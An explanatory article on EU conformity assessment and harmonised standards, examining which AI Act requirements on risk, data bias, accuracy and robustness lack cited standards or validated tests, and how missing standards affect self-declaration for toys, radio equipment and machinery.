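# Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act when no validated test exists

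## What does EU product-safety law require, and what does a harmonised standard add?

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows, before selling a product in the European Union, that the product meets the legal requirements. Its visible result is the CE mark on the base of a kettle or the box of a toy. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, as amended in 2026, applies the same procedure to software, so a firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants goes through much the same steps as a firm that sells kettles. The fullest official account of the system is the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). The guide is not binding, but the accountancy body ICAEW, in *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), describes it as key to interpreting the rules.

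### From detailed rules to essential requirements

Before 1985, most European product laws went into great technical detail. According to the European Commission, national authorities wrote them that way because they usually distrusted firms on health and safety. Every member state had to agree to each European law, which slowed adoption.

In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), a case about a French liqueur, the Court of Justice held that a member state could keep out goods from another member state only if they failed "essential requirements". European law therefore had little need for rules beyond these requirements, since breaking them could never justify a ban. The Council of Ministers, where the national governments sit, drew that conclusion in a resolution of 7 May 1985 that became known as the New Approach.

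Under the New Approach, legislators write only the essential requirements, which are legally binding results that a product must achieve. They don't specify how to achieve or measure those results. The European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI provide the technical detail in harmonised standards, written at the Commission's request. Manufacturers can choose whether to follow these standards. The New Approach produced some 27 directives, compared with about 700 traditional ones for industrial products, but each of the 27 covers a wide range of goods. More than 3,600 harmonised standards now support EU law, according to a document of the Danish parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget, 2025).

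In 2008 the EU overhauled the system under the name New Legislative Framework. One of its two main texts, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), is a template for later product laws, with model articles and a set of assessment procedures for legislators to choose from. The Decision cannot legally bind those legislators, but its recitals describe a "clear political commitment", and legislators who depart from the template should justify doing so. Its central instruction, in Article 3, is that product laws should restrict themselves to essential requirements, stated as results, and may contain detailed specifications where essential requirements are impossible or inappropriate.

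### One kettle, from risk analysis to shop

A firm that wants to sell an electric kettle starts with a risk analysis. The kettle could give someone a shock, scald them, or catch fire when it boils dry. The firm has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as filling the kettle past the line, as well as proper use. It then uses the list of hazards to work out which EU laws apply and which of their essential requirements are relevant to the kettle. If the kettle connects to a phone app, the rules on radio equipment also apply.

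Next the firm chooses how to meet each requirement. For most of them, it will probably use harmonised standards on household appliances and run the tests they contain, such as measuring how much current leaks to the outer casing. It records the design, risk analysis and test results in a file called the technical documentation. For an ordinary kettle, the law then lets the firm assess conformity on its own. EU texts call this procedure "internal control", and it amounts to self-declaration.

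The firm signs a declaration that it has shown that the kettle meets the requirements, and puts the CE mark on it, visibly and indelibly. It adds its name and address, a batch or serial number, and instructions in a language buyers can easily understand. The kettle can then be sold anywhere in the EU.

No public official has examined the kettle when the manufacturer affixes the CE mark. By affixing it, the manufacturer declares that the kettle conforms and, in the words of the European Parliament and Council, "takes full responsibility therefor". Most official checks come later, when market surveillance authorities examine products already on sale, and these authorities can order correction or withdrawal. The manufacturer must hand over its documentation if an authority makes a reasoned request, and must act without being asked if it has reason to believe that the kettle does not conform.

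### What citation in the Official Journal changes

A harmonised standard gains special legal effect when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, not when a standards organisation adopts it. Once the reference is published, authorities must presume that a product following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity.

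A kettle maker that follows the cited standard does not have to argue that the standard's leakage limit is low enough, because the presumption of conformity covers that. A maker with an unusual design is free to write its own tests instead, but it gets no presumption. The European Commission expects its file to explain in more detail how those tests establish conformity, for instance through a deeper risk assessment or an analysis of the gaps between its specifications and the law.

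In *Conformity assessment without current or listed harmonised European standards (hEN)*, a guide for its members, the German digital industry association Bitkom describes the effect of citation as a reversal of the burden of proof. That slightly overstates the effect, because a maker who follows the standard still has to keep a full file and produce it on request. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe a shift in the evidentiary burden. A provider (the AI Act's word for the developer who puts a system on the market under its own name) can point to a shared method instead of defending its own "line by line". Once the Commission has cited the standard, the provider no longer has to argue, for most purposes, that the method is adequate.

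The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard aims to cover, which an annex to the standard normally lists. A manufacturer who applies half of the relevant clauses gets the presumption for that half, because the Decision extends it to "parts thereof", although Bitkom's guide ties it to applying the standard in full. Naming a standard in the declaration without applying it does not give the presumption. Following the international version of a standard does not give it either, even if the European text is nearly identical, because only the European version carries the citation. The manufacturer remains responsible for the risk analysis in every case, since a standard may not cover every hazard of a particular product.

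The Commission checks each standard before citing it, and can refuse to cite it or cite it with restrictions. Member states and the European Parliament can object before or after citation. Bitkom gives the example of EN 302 194-2, a radio standard that the Commission cited with a restriction, so that following it gives no presumption of conformity with the radio requirements on receivers.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that it estimates would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The regulation would set firmer deadlines and let interim documents support a claim of conformity while work on the full standard continues. It would also clarify the use of common specifications, which are technical requirements that the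 Commission adopts itself as a fallback. Parliament and Council still have to examine the proposal. The Commission is also revising the New Legislative Framework, according to the *European Product Act* notes from the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, but the AI Act follows the 2008 version.

### Who carries out the assessment

Self-declaration is the least demanding of the procedures, called modules, in the Decision. The more demanding ones involve a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated.

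| Module | What happens | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| A | Internal control of production | The manufacturer alone |
| A1, A2 | Internal control, plus supervised checks on products | The manufacturer, with an accredited in-house body or a notified body for the checks |
| B, then C, D, E or F | Examination of a specimen or design, then a procedure to keep production in line with it | A notified body for the design; its part in production varies |
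| G | Verification of each individual unit | A notified body |
| H, H1 | Full quality assurance; H1 adds an examination of the design | A notified body, which approves and audits the quality system |

Legislators choose among these modules for each law. Under Article 4 of the Decision, they should consider the type of product and the nature of its risks, and avoid modules too burdensome for those risks. A maker of mass-produced kettles would gain little from certifying each one, whereas a single large installation may well warrant its own inspection.

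The manufacturer stays responsible under every module. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore best placed to carry out the complete procedure. This argument is fair for products whose makers understand them well. Under some laws, including those on toys, lifts and radio equipment, using a cited standard also affects which modules the manufacturer may choose. For those products, a missing standard can change who must be convinced that the product complies, as well as how much the manufacturer must explain.

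### Recital 11 and the case without a standard

If standards are voluntary, it must be possible to judge a product without them. Otherwise standards would be compulsory in practice, and the standards organisations would in effect be writing the law. Under recital 11 of the Decision, essential requirements should be precise enough to create binding obligations, and worded so that conformity can be assessed "even in the absence of harmonised standards" or where the manufacturer has chosen not to use them.

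Everything the law does about a missing standard depends on this premise, which holds for the kettle. A firm without a standard could look up in textbooks how much current endangers a person, measure the leakage with an ordinary instrument, and explain its safety margin to an inspector. The European Commission allows manufacturers to develop solutions this way, from "general engineering or scientific knowledge" in the published literature. New kinds of product can therefore reach the market years before any committee has written a standard for them.

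But the recital is about how legislation is drafted, and a legislator can state an obligation clearly without settling whether anyone knows how to measure compliance. The recital also has limited legal weight, because recitals explain a legal act but impose no duties. This one adds that the degree of detail will depend on the sector.

The European Commission says the New Approach is appropriate only where legislators can separate essential requirements from technical specifications, the products are similar enough for common requirements, and the hazards are "suitable for standardisation". It is debatable whether AI meets these conditions. Bisconti and Galisai point out that standardisation assumes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and that AI weakens this assumption. The same model can give different outputs for the same input. Its behaviour depends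 on data that the provider may not control, and it changes with updates after launch.

They nevertheless regard standards as both possible and necessary, and their description of assessment without standards usefully qualifies recital 11. Each provider would have to devise its own way to prove conformity, and assessors would find it hard to compare one provider's evidence with another's. Assessment would still be possible but less consistent, and two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same system without either making a mistake.

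### "State of the art" as a legal yardstick

Essential requirements can stay unchanged for decades because what they demand depends on the technical knowledge of the day. The European Commission takes this to be the knowledge available when the manufacturer places the product on the market. This applies to each item, not to the design, so a kettle placed on the market in 2027 is judged by the knowledge of 2027 even if its design is ten years old.

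This yardstick is usually called the state of the art. In EU product law, the phrase means the generally acknowledged level of technical knowledge and practice, not the newest and best, as it does in everyday English. Article 8 of the AI Act uses the same idea, requiring compliance in light of a system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In German usage, Bitkom separates "the state of the art in science and technology", the strictest clause, which follows the latest findings, from the "recognised rules of technology", which cover only what is generally recognised and proven in practice. Because the EU phrase includes "generally acknowledged", it is much less strict than the first of these.

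A month-old paper that proposes a new way to measure whether a chatbot misleads its users, for example, is the latest research but not yet the state of the art. A provider does not fall below the level the law requires just because it has never heard of the paper. It also cannot treat the paper as settled authority. If other laboratories repeat the result and adopt the method, the method may become part of the state of the art without any change in the law.

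Cited standards are supposed to reflect the state of the art, but they can fall behind it. A kettle maker who follows an outdated cited standard keeps the presumption of conformity. But Bitkom warns that after an accident, the maker may have to prove that the outdated level of safety did not cause the damage. It advises manufacturers to apply both the cited edition and the newer one, and to name both in the declaration.

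This criterion depends on some agreement among specialists. If no test for a property is generally acknowledged, the criterion gives the manufacturer no method to follow, but the requirement still applies.

### Validated tests, and four ways to lack one

A validated test is one shown to measure the property in question, with known error and repeatable results, for the population or language it is used on. The term is not among the seventeen definitions in the Decision's model articles. Engineers who work on kettles seldom need it, because measuring leakage current meets every part of the definition. The current relates in a known way to the danger of shock, the instrument has a known error, and a second laboratory will get nearly the same figure.

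An AI test can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining repeatability as stability of the measured property under controlled variation, because requiring identical outputs would be too strict. They also propose that laboratories report confidence intervals and the variance between runs. These changes would deal with error and repeatability, but they would not show that the score represents the property that matters under the law. Bisconti and Galisai observe that benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance.

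People often say that "there is no standard" for some requirement when they mean one of four different things.

The mildest case is the absence of a cited standard. A kettle maker may use a new edition of the appliance standard before the Commission has published its reference. Publication will not change the tests, so the maker lacks only the presumption of conformity. The provider of an AI system that looks for fractures in X-ray images can be in the same position. The provider can count how many confirmed fractures the system finds and how often it raises a false alarm, using long-established medical measures, whether or not a standard for the AI Act prescribes them. Recital 11 fits this case well.

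Some standards prescribe a process and contain no test method. One example is the ISO 9000 series on quality management, which the EU built into its assessment modules. A kettle factory can follow it exactly, but no clause sets how hot a kettle's handle may get. An AI standard might likewise require the provider of a recruitment program to look for bias, record what it finds and act on it, without giving a method for measuring bias. Such standards deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because if the Commission cites one as covering a requirement, the provider can gain the presumption of conformity for a result that nobody has measured. How far this happens depends on the annex that maps the standard's clauses to the law, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and invites litigation.

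A standard may also contain a good test method but no pass mark. Laboratories can measure a household appliance's noise in decibels by an agreed procedure, but that procedure does not set a noise limit. The European Commission notes that harmonised standards provide numerical values only "in some cases". For AI standards that apply across all sectors, leaving out the pass mark is almost unavoidable. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a miss rate that would be acceptable in content moderation but unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They would leave the thresholds to further standards for each sector. More measurement alone will not produce a threshold, because someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

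The hardest case is a property that no test has been shown to measure. Diesel cars were an example for years. The official laboratory test had a precise procedure and a legal limit, but cars that passed it emitted several times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, so the results did not track the pollution that people breathed. (Cars come under a separate system of detailed rules and official approval, so neither guards against this problem.) The AI counterpart might be a chatbot's potential to manipulate its users. A provider can ask the chatbot a set of scripted questions and report a score. Bisconti and Galisai doubt that a single score can capture such a property, which depends on context and calls for tests built around realistic scenarios. The score's meaning remains unknown until someone shows that a low score goes with less manipulation in actual use.

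These cases need different remedies. The Commission can resolve the first by publishing a reference, and a standards committee can write a missing method or threshold if the knowledge exists and its members can agree. An unvalidated test needs research. Citing a standard that relies on one could do harm, because a standard with a precise procedure and a firm pass mark would bring the presumption of conformity even if its test measured something other than what it was meant to measure.

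## Which AI Act requirements still lack a standard or a test?

The AI Act's main product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is a product regulated under one of the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. An inspector can check several of the requirements more or less by looking, such as whether the system keeps logs. Articles 9, 10 and 15 are harder to check because a provider can meet them only by measuring something.

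### Risk and predefined thresholds

Under Article 9, the provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and ensure the remaining risk is "acceptable". Before launch, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act contains no such metrics or thresholds, but they must be defined before the test so that a provider cannot choose a pass mark to fit the results.

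Suppose the provider of a system that finds fractures in X-ray images decides in advance that it may miss at most 5% of them. In a test on 200 images with confirmed fractures, the system misses six, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 1% to 6%, so the true rate could still exceed the limit. With 60 misses in 2,000 images, the interval would narrow to roughly 2% to 4%. Article 9 does not specify whether the measured rate or the upper end of the interval must stay below the threshold. A careful provider would use the upper end, but another could defend using the measured rate.

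For injuries of this kind, a sound method exists and only the pass mark is missing. Risks to fundamental rights are harder to measure. A provider can count wrongful rejections only if it can recognise them, and there is no generally acknowledged scale for intrusions on privacy or dignity. A standard can prescribe a process for considering these risks, but there is no validated test for it to include.

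### Representative data

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the people and setting the provider intends the system for. The provider must also look for and take measures against biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

Checking whether data are "sufficiently representative" is partly ordinary statistics. A firm that sells a recruitment program can compare the ages and sexes in its data with those of the workforce. The method is sound, but the Act doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number. The comparison also works only for recorded characteristics, and data that match the workforce in age may still contain very little text in some of the applicants' languages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the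 Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, helps a little with unrecorded characteristics. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards, and the amendment extends that permission to the organisations that use such systems and to other AI systems and models.

It is harder to say whether a test for bias exists, because several reasonable measures give conflicting results. In the invented example below, a recruitment program sorts two groups of applicants.

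| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| All applicants selected | 45 | 24 |
| Qualified share of those selected | 89% | 67% |

Suppose a hiring program has the same error rates for groups A and B, but it selects applicants from group A almost twice as often, and those it selects from group B are more often unqualified. As long as the groups differ in the share of qualified applicants and the program makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all these measures equal at once. Each measure is easy to compute and repeatable, but Article 10 does not specify which of them counts.

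The table also depends on knowing who is qualified. If the "qualified" label comes from past hiring decisions, it may contain the bias that the provider is looking for. In that case, none of the measures is a validated test of discrimination.

### Accuracy and robustness

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout its life. The provider chooses the accuracy metrics and must declare them, along with the system's accuracy levels, in the instructions for use.

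Accuracy is easiest to measure when the correct answer can be established later. Follow-up scans and a second radiologist can usually establish whether a bone was broken, so the fracture system lacks little more than a cited standard and a pass mark. A recruitment firm may find out how well the people it hired perform, but it never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. It can measure how often the program agrees with past recruiters, but this shows only how well the program imitates them. The gap under Article 15 therefore depends on the system, and recruitment systems may well lack any validated test of accuracy.

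Existing tests also cover only part of the Act's robustness requirement. The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, and resilient against people who try to manipulate them. Providers can test for disturbances they can specify in advance, for example by blurring X-ray images or adding noise to them and recording how far accuracy falls, but there is no legal pass mark. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality portal, lists an international series on the robustness of neural networks among the standards already published. Tests against deliberate attacks show only that the system withstood the attacks tried, not that it would withstand attacks nobody has thought of yet.

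The legislators foresaw some of these gaps, and Article 15(2) obliges the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". The duty is weak, with no deadline and no specific deliverable. By late October 2026, no measurement method carried a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The closest to a result are unfinished documents in Portail Qualité's list, including a European draft on evaluating computer vision systems and international drafts on evaluating language systems and measuring classification performance. These drafts are hard to credit to the Commission's encouragement, since the last two come from an international committee with its own programme.

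### Two missed deadlines and one cited standard

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission first asked them for AI Act standards in May 2023, before the Act was adopted, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives that request the number M/593. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* of 23 June 2025, numbered M/613, repealed and replaced it, with a new deadline of August 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

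In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry, in which national members and stakeholders comment and vote, has a positive outcome. JTC 21 will then deal with the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and it is an understandable response to two missed deadlines. But someone who objects during the enquiry that a draft contains no usable test may have to wait for the second edition, while providers already claim a presumption of conformity under the first.

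EN 18286, on quality management, is the only AI Act standard to complete the standardisation process so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Providers gained the presumption of conformity only on 14 October, when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The European Parliament gives October as the month of publication, but that is the month of the citation.

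EN 18286 supports Article 17, which covers how a provider assigns responsibilities, which tests it runs and when, and how it keeps records. Article 17 also requires the provider to document how it will ensure compliance where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement. A provider could do all of this and still sell a system that misses a third of all fractures. The first presumption of conformity under the AI Act therefore comes from a process standard and does not cover accuracy.

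The other standards were still in development in October 2026. The table gives the latest known stage of those that matter most for measurement. Its details come from Portail Qualité, two iTeh Standards catalogue entries (*AI Risk Management*, 2026, and *prEN 18282*), and two national standards bodies, Germany's DIN (*AI trustworthiness framework*) and Serbia's ISS (*prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, 2025).

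| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| Data quality (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | New project, begun 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Formerly part of prEN 18229-2 | Comment period on the old draft closed 6 January 2026; present place unclear |
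| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |

The forecasts deserve some scepticism because the risk-management draft went to enquiry about fifteen months after the February 2025 deadline listed by iTeh Standards. In Germany, the enquiry closed on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

Accuracy looks like the requirement most likely to be left without a standard. JTC 21 had a combined draft on accuracy and robustness, which was open for comment until January 2026. It then rearranged the series, reassigned that draft's number to transparency, and in August opened a separate project for accuracy. Work on the risk-management standard began in April 2024, so it will have taken almost three years if it appears on time. An accuracy standard that took as long would arrive in the summer of 2029.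 It will probably be quicker, because the committee can reuse the old text and skip the formal vote. Portail Qualité's July list of major European drafts has no separate title for robustness.

For general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested standards by October 2026.

### Fixed dates, whether or not standards exist

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave providers of high-risk systems a transition period of two or three years, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The obligations would have started in August 2026 for most Annex III systems and in August 2027 for Annex I systems. By late 2025 it was clear that the standards would not be ready by August 2026.

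In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the obligations start six months (Annex III systems) or twelve months (Annex I systems) after it decided that adequate standards or other aids existed, and no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and Council removed the link to standards and kept the two final dates, so the obligations now apply from those dates even if JTC 21 finishes no more standards by then.

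Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *PE-CONS 30/1/26 REV 1* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's timeline puts the adoption on 29 May, before either vote, which must be an error.

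The proposal already contained the same final dates, so the change did not take time away from providers. It removed the possibility of an earlier start and the Commission's power to set one. Fixed dates are easier to plan for. They also remove an incentive to delay, because under the proposal slow progress in the committees could have postponed the obligations, and some of the people who draft standards work for firms that must comply. The drawback is that a provider may have to meet a requirement for which no cited standard exists, although this is not new in EU product law.

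Some standards may arrive in time. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. At that pace, a risk-management standard published at the end of March 2027 could carry a presumption of conformity by the summer, about five months before the first date. That would leave little time to rebuild a test programme, so a provider would be unwise to wait for the standard.

The amending regulation also created a measurement problem with a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers certain AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It extends to systems not meant for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently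 reduce" the likelihood of such output. It does not specify how often a determined user may succeed before the reduction stops being sufficient. Harmonised standards under the Act give no presumption of conformity with its prohibitions, so completing them would not settle this question.

### Would finished standards close the gap?

The European Union describes standards as providing "technical solutions" and gives their delay as one reason why compliance has proved more burdensome than expected, but the standards may not settle how much risk is acceptable. The best available evidence is the risk-management draft. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, providers will have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider of a system that detects fractures, for example, will have to decide for itself how many missed fractures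 are acceptable and record the decision.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argued more broadly in 2026 that the finished standards will prescribe process and leave metrics and thresholds to providers. If they are right, two firms with competing recruitment programs could follow the same standard and set very different limits on wrongful rejections. If the Commission had cited that standard without restriction, both could claim the presumption of conformity. An authority could still challenge the laxer firm, but it would have no agreed number to cite in showing that the firm's limit was unacceptable.

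The missing thresholds may, however, reflect the division of labour that Bisconti and Galisai propose, in which general standards supply the methods and sector-specific standards, known as profiles, supply the numbers. For the fracture system, the general standard would define the miss rate and require a confidence interval. A medical profile would then specify which patients the test must include and how high the upper end of that interval may be. Radiologists already argue about such figures, and a committee could plausibly reach agreement.

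Under recital 21 of the amended Act, the Commission should request further standardisation documents for firms that must comply with both the AI Act and one of the product laws in Annex I. Those documents are supposed to build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited. So far it has cited only one for the AI Act, on quality management, so the new documents have little to build on.

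Recital 21 concerns Annex I, where medical devices and machinery have established committees and long experience of testing. But much of the difficulty with measurement is in Annex III, in systems that judge job applicants or students. (Credit scoring may be an exception, since banks and their supervisors have validated credit models for decades.) Sector profiles are therefore likely to come first where measurement already works reasonably well.

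The case for combining general methods with sector profiles is convincing for accuracy, where the correct answer later becomes known, and for robustness against specified disturbances. It is much weaker for fundamental rights, because a sector profile cannot make an invalid test valid. A limit on a bias score means little if the score does not track discrimination against real applicants.

Portail Qualité counted 44 published standards from the international AI committee in July 2026 and another 48 in development. One, from 2024, covers the treatment of unwanted bias in machine learning. Providers can use these standards as evidence of the state of the art, although they bring no presumption of conformity. The main problem is a lack of agreement on which errors matter most and how many of them people should have to tolerate, and the standards cannot provide that agreement.

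### Who makes the choices?

Such choices are partly political, so it matters who sits on the drafting committees. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group that tracks corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21 and the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission answered that it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and that the drafting process should therefore be open. It also alleged that a few large companies dominate the work.

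In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission said it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal conditions, but that it will check whether each standard offers a guaranteed level of protection before citing it. It could therefore refuse to cite a standard whose lack of metrics or thresholds left people unprotected, though it could not add the metrics or thresholds itself.

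On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request very probably arises from the same complaint. She cannot compel the Commission to comply. Greater openness would let outsiders see who argued for or against a threshold, but it would not produce a validated test. At present even reading a draft can cost money, as DIN charges at least €173.40 for the German and English edition of the risk-management draft.

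## When does a missing standard take away the right to self-declare?

EU law has no general rule on whether a missing standard takes away the right to self-declare. Each product law has its own rule, and under some of them a manufacturer loses the right in some cases but not others. A plain electric kettle never needs a notified body, because the EU's rules on household electrical goods allow only self-declaration. If the maker adds Wi-Fi, the kettle becomes radio equipment, and a notified body may then have to do part of the assessment if a standard is missing.

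### Toys, radio equipment and machinery

Toys have the simplest strict rule. Under the EU's *Directive 2009/48/EC*, a notified body must examine a specimen of the toy if no cited standards cover all the relevant safety requirements, if the maker has not fully applied the cited standards, if the Commission cited one of them with a restriction, or if the maker thinks the toy needs outside verification. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* will replace the directive, but most of it applies only from 1 August 2030, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

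Under the consolidated Radio Equipment Directive (European Union, 2024), a missing standard takes away the right to self-declare for only some requirements. Article 17 lets makers self-declare on electrical safety, electromagnetic interference and charging whether or not standards exist. For the use of the radio spectrum, and for special requirements such as cybersecurity, they may self-declare only if they have applied cited standards in full. Otherwise a notified body must assess the product, but only against those requirements. The maker of a Wi-Fi kettle may therefore need a notified body to assess its cybersecurity but can still assess its electrical safety itself.

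Under Article 25 of the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, the right to self-declare depends on the type of machine. Makers can self-declare most machines. For one list of more dangerous types, which includes chainsaws, they can self-declare only if they follow standards or common specifications that are specific to the machine and cover all the relevant requirements. For a second, shorter list, which includes safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, they always need a notified body.

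| Product or requirement | Cited standards fully applied | Standards missing or not fully applied |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | Self-declaration | Notified body |
| Radio equipment: electrical safety, interference, charging | Self-declaration | Self-declaration |
| Radio equipment: spectrum use, cybersecurity and other special requirements | Self-declaration | Notified body |
| Machinery: most types | Self-declaration | Self-declaration |
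| Machinery: first list, such as chainsaws | Self-declaration | Notified body |
| Machinery: second list, such as self-evolving safety components | Notified body | Notified body |

Where a law makes self-declaration depend on standards, a standard's official status determines whether a maker can self-declare, however good the standard's tests are. Great Britain, which kept a version of the toy rule after leaving the EU, is an example. According to the British government guidance *Using harmonised standards to place CE marked products on the market*, a maker that follows a European toy standard cannot self-declare a CE-marked toy for the British market if Britain has designated no identical standard. The maker must have a specimen examined, even though the toy and the tests are the same as in the EU.

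### The radio cybersecurity rules

The largest recent test of a conditional rule concerned the cybersecurity of connected devices. The Radio Equipment Directive contains requirements to protect networks, safeguard personal data and guard users against fraud, but they apply only to the classes of product that the Commission names. In October 2021 the Commission adopted Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30, which named internet-connected devices, among others. It entered into force on 1 February 2022, and manufacturers were to comply from 1 August 2024.

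Nobody had written harmonised standards on these subjects before. In August 2022 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by 30 September 2023, but they replied that they needed at least nine more months. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) moved the starting date to 1 August 2025. The Commission acknowledged that standards are voluntary, but reasoned that compliance without them would be "very cumbersome".

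The consultation on the postponement drew 45 responses, 36 of them from industry, according to the memorandum to the draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2023). Some respondents wanted security measures urgently because they thought wireless devices were unsafe, others wanted a longer delay, and certain laboratories considered themselves ready to start testing. The Commission left the draft unchanged, arguing that with standards in place, manufacturers could assess themselves and notified bodies would have a benchmark. In effect, it preserved self-declaration for most manufacturers but gave them another year in which they could sell insecure devices without breaking these rules.

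The three standards, EN 18031-1, -2 and -3, came out in August 2024, according to the certification company BSI. The requirements were originally due to start applying that month. The compliance consultancy IBF Solutions reported that consultants from the auditing firm EY had evaluated the standards for citation, given a negative verdict and recommended rewording parts of them. IBF Solutions warned that if the Commission had not cited the standards by 1 August 2025, a notified body would have to verify the equipment concerned.

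*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* of 28 January 2025 cited all three standards six months before the deadline, with four restrictions.

One of them is the formality that the sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption of conformity, because they contain explanations and examples but no specifications.

The best-known restriction concerns passwords. Clauses 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2 of each standard let a manufacturer allow users not to set any password. The European Commission considered that this option would not properly address the risk of unauthorised access, so a manufacturer that uses it loses the presumption of conformity. For example, the manufacturer of a Wi-Fi kettle can still self-declare if the kettle's app requires a password, but must use a notified body if the app lets the buyer skip it.

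A similar restriction applies to toys and childcare products under EN 18031-2. Clauses 6.1.3 to 6.1.6 accept several access control methods, some of which may be incompatible with control by a parent or guardian. A maker that ensures such control keeps the presumption of conformity.

Makers of equipment that handles money, by contrast, can't avoid third-party assessment through their choice of design. Clause 6.3.2.4 of EN 18031-3 accepts four approaches to secure software updates, based on digital signatures, secure communication, access control or something else. The European Commission judged that none is enough on its own to protect financial assets. In its *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024*, the Commission explains that a product to which this clause applies gets no presumption of conformity "regardless of the design of the product", and that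 third-party assessment is mandatory. The maker of a payment terminal that combines signatures with a secure connection therefore can't self-declare on this point, even though the terminal may well be safe.

The Commission knew what a secure product should do about passwords, so it could in effect write the correction into the citation. For updates to financial equipment, it found the standard's criteria inadequate but supplied no others. A notified body that examines a payment terminal can judge it more independently than the manufacturer, which is valuable, but it has no better agreed criterion to apply.

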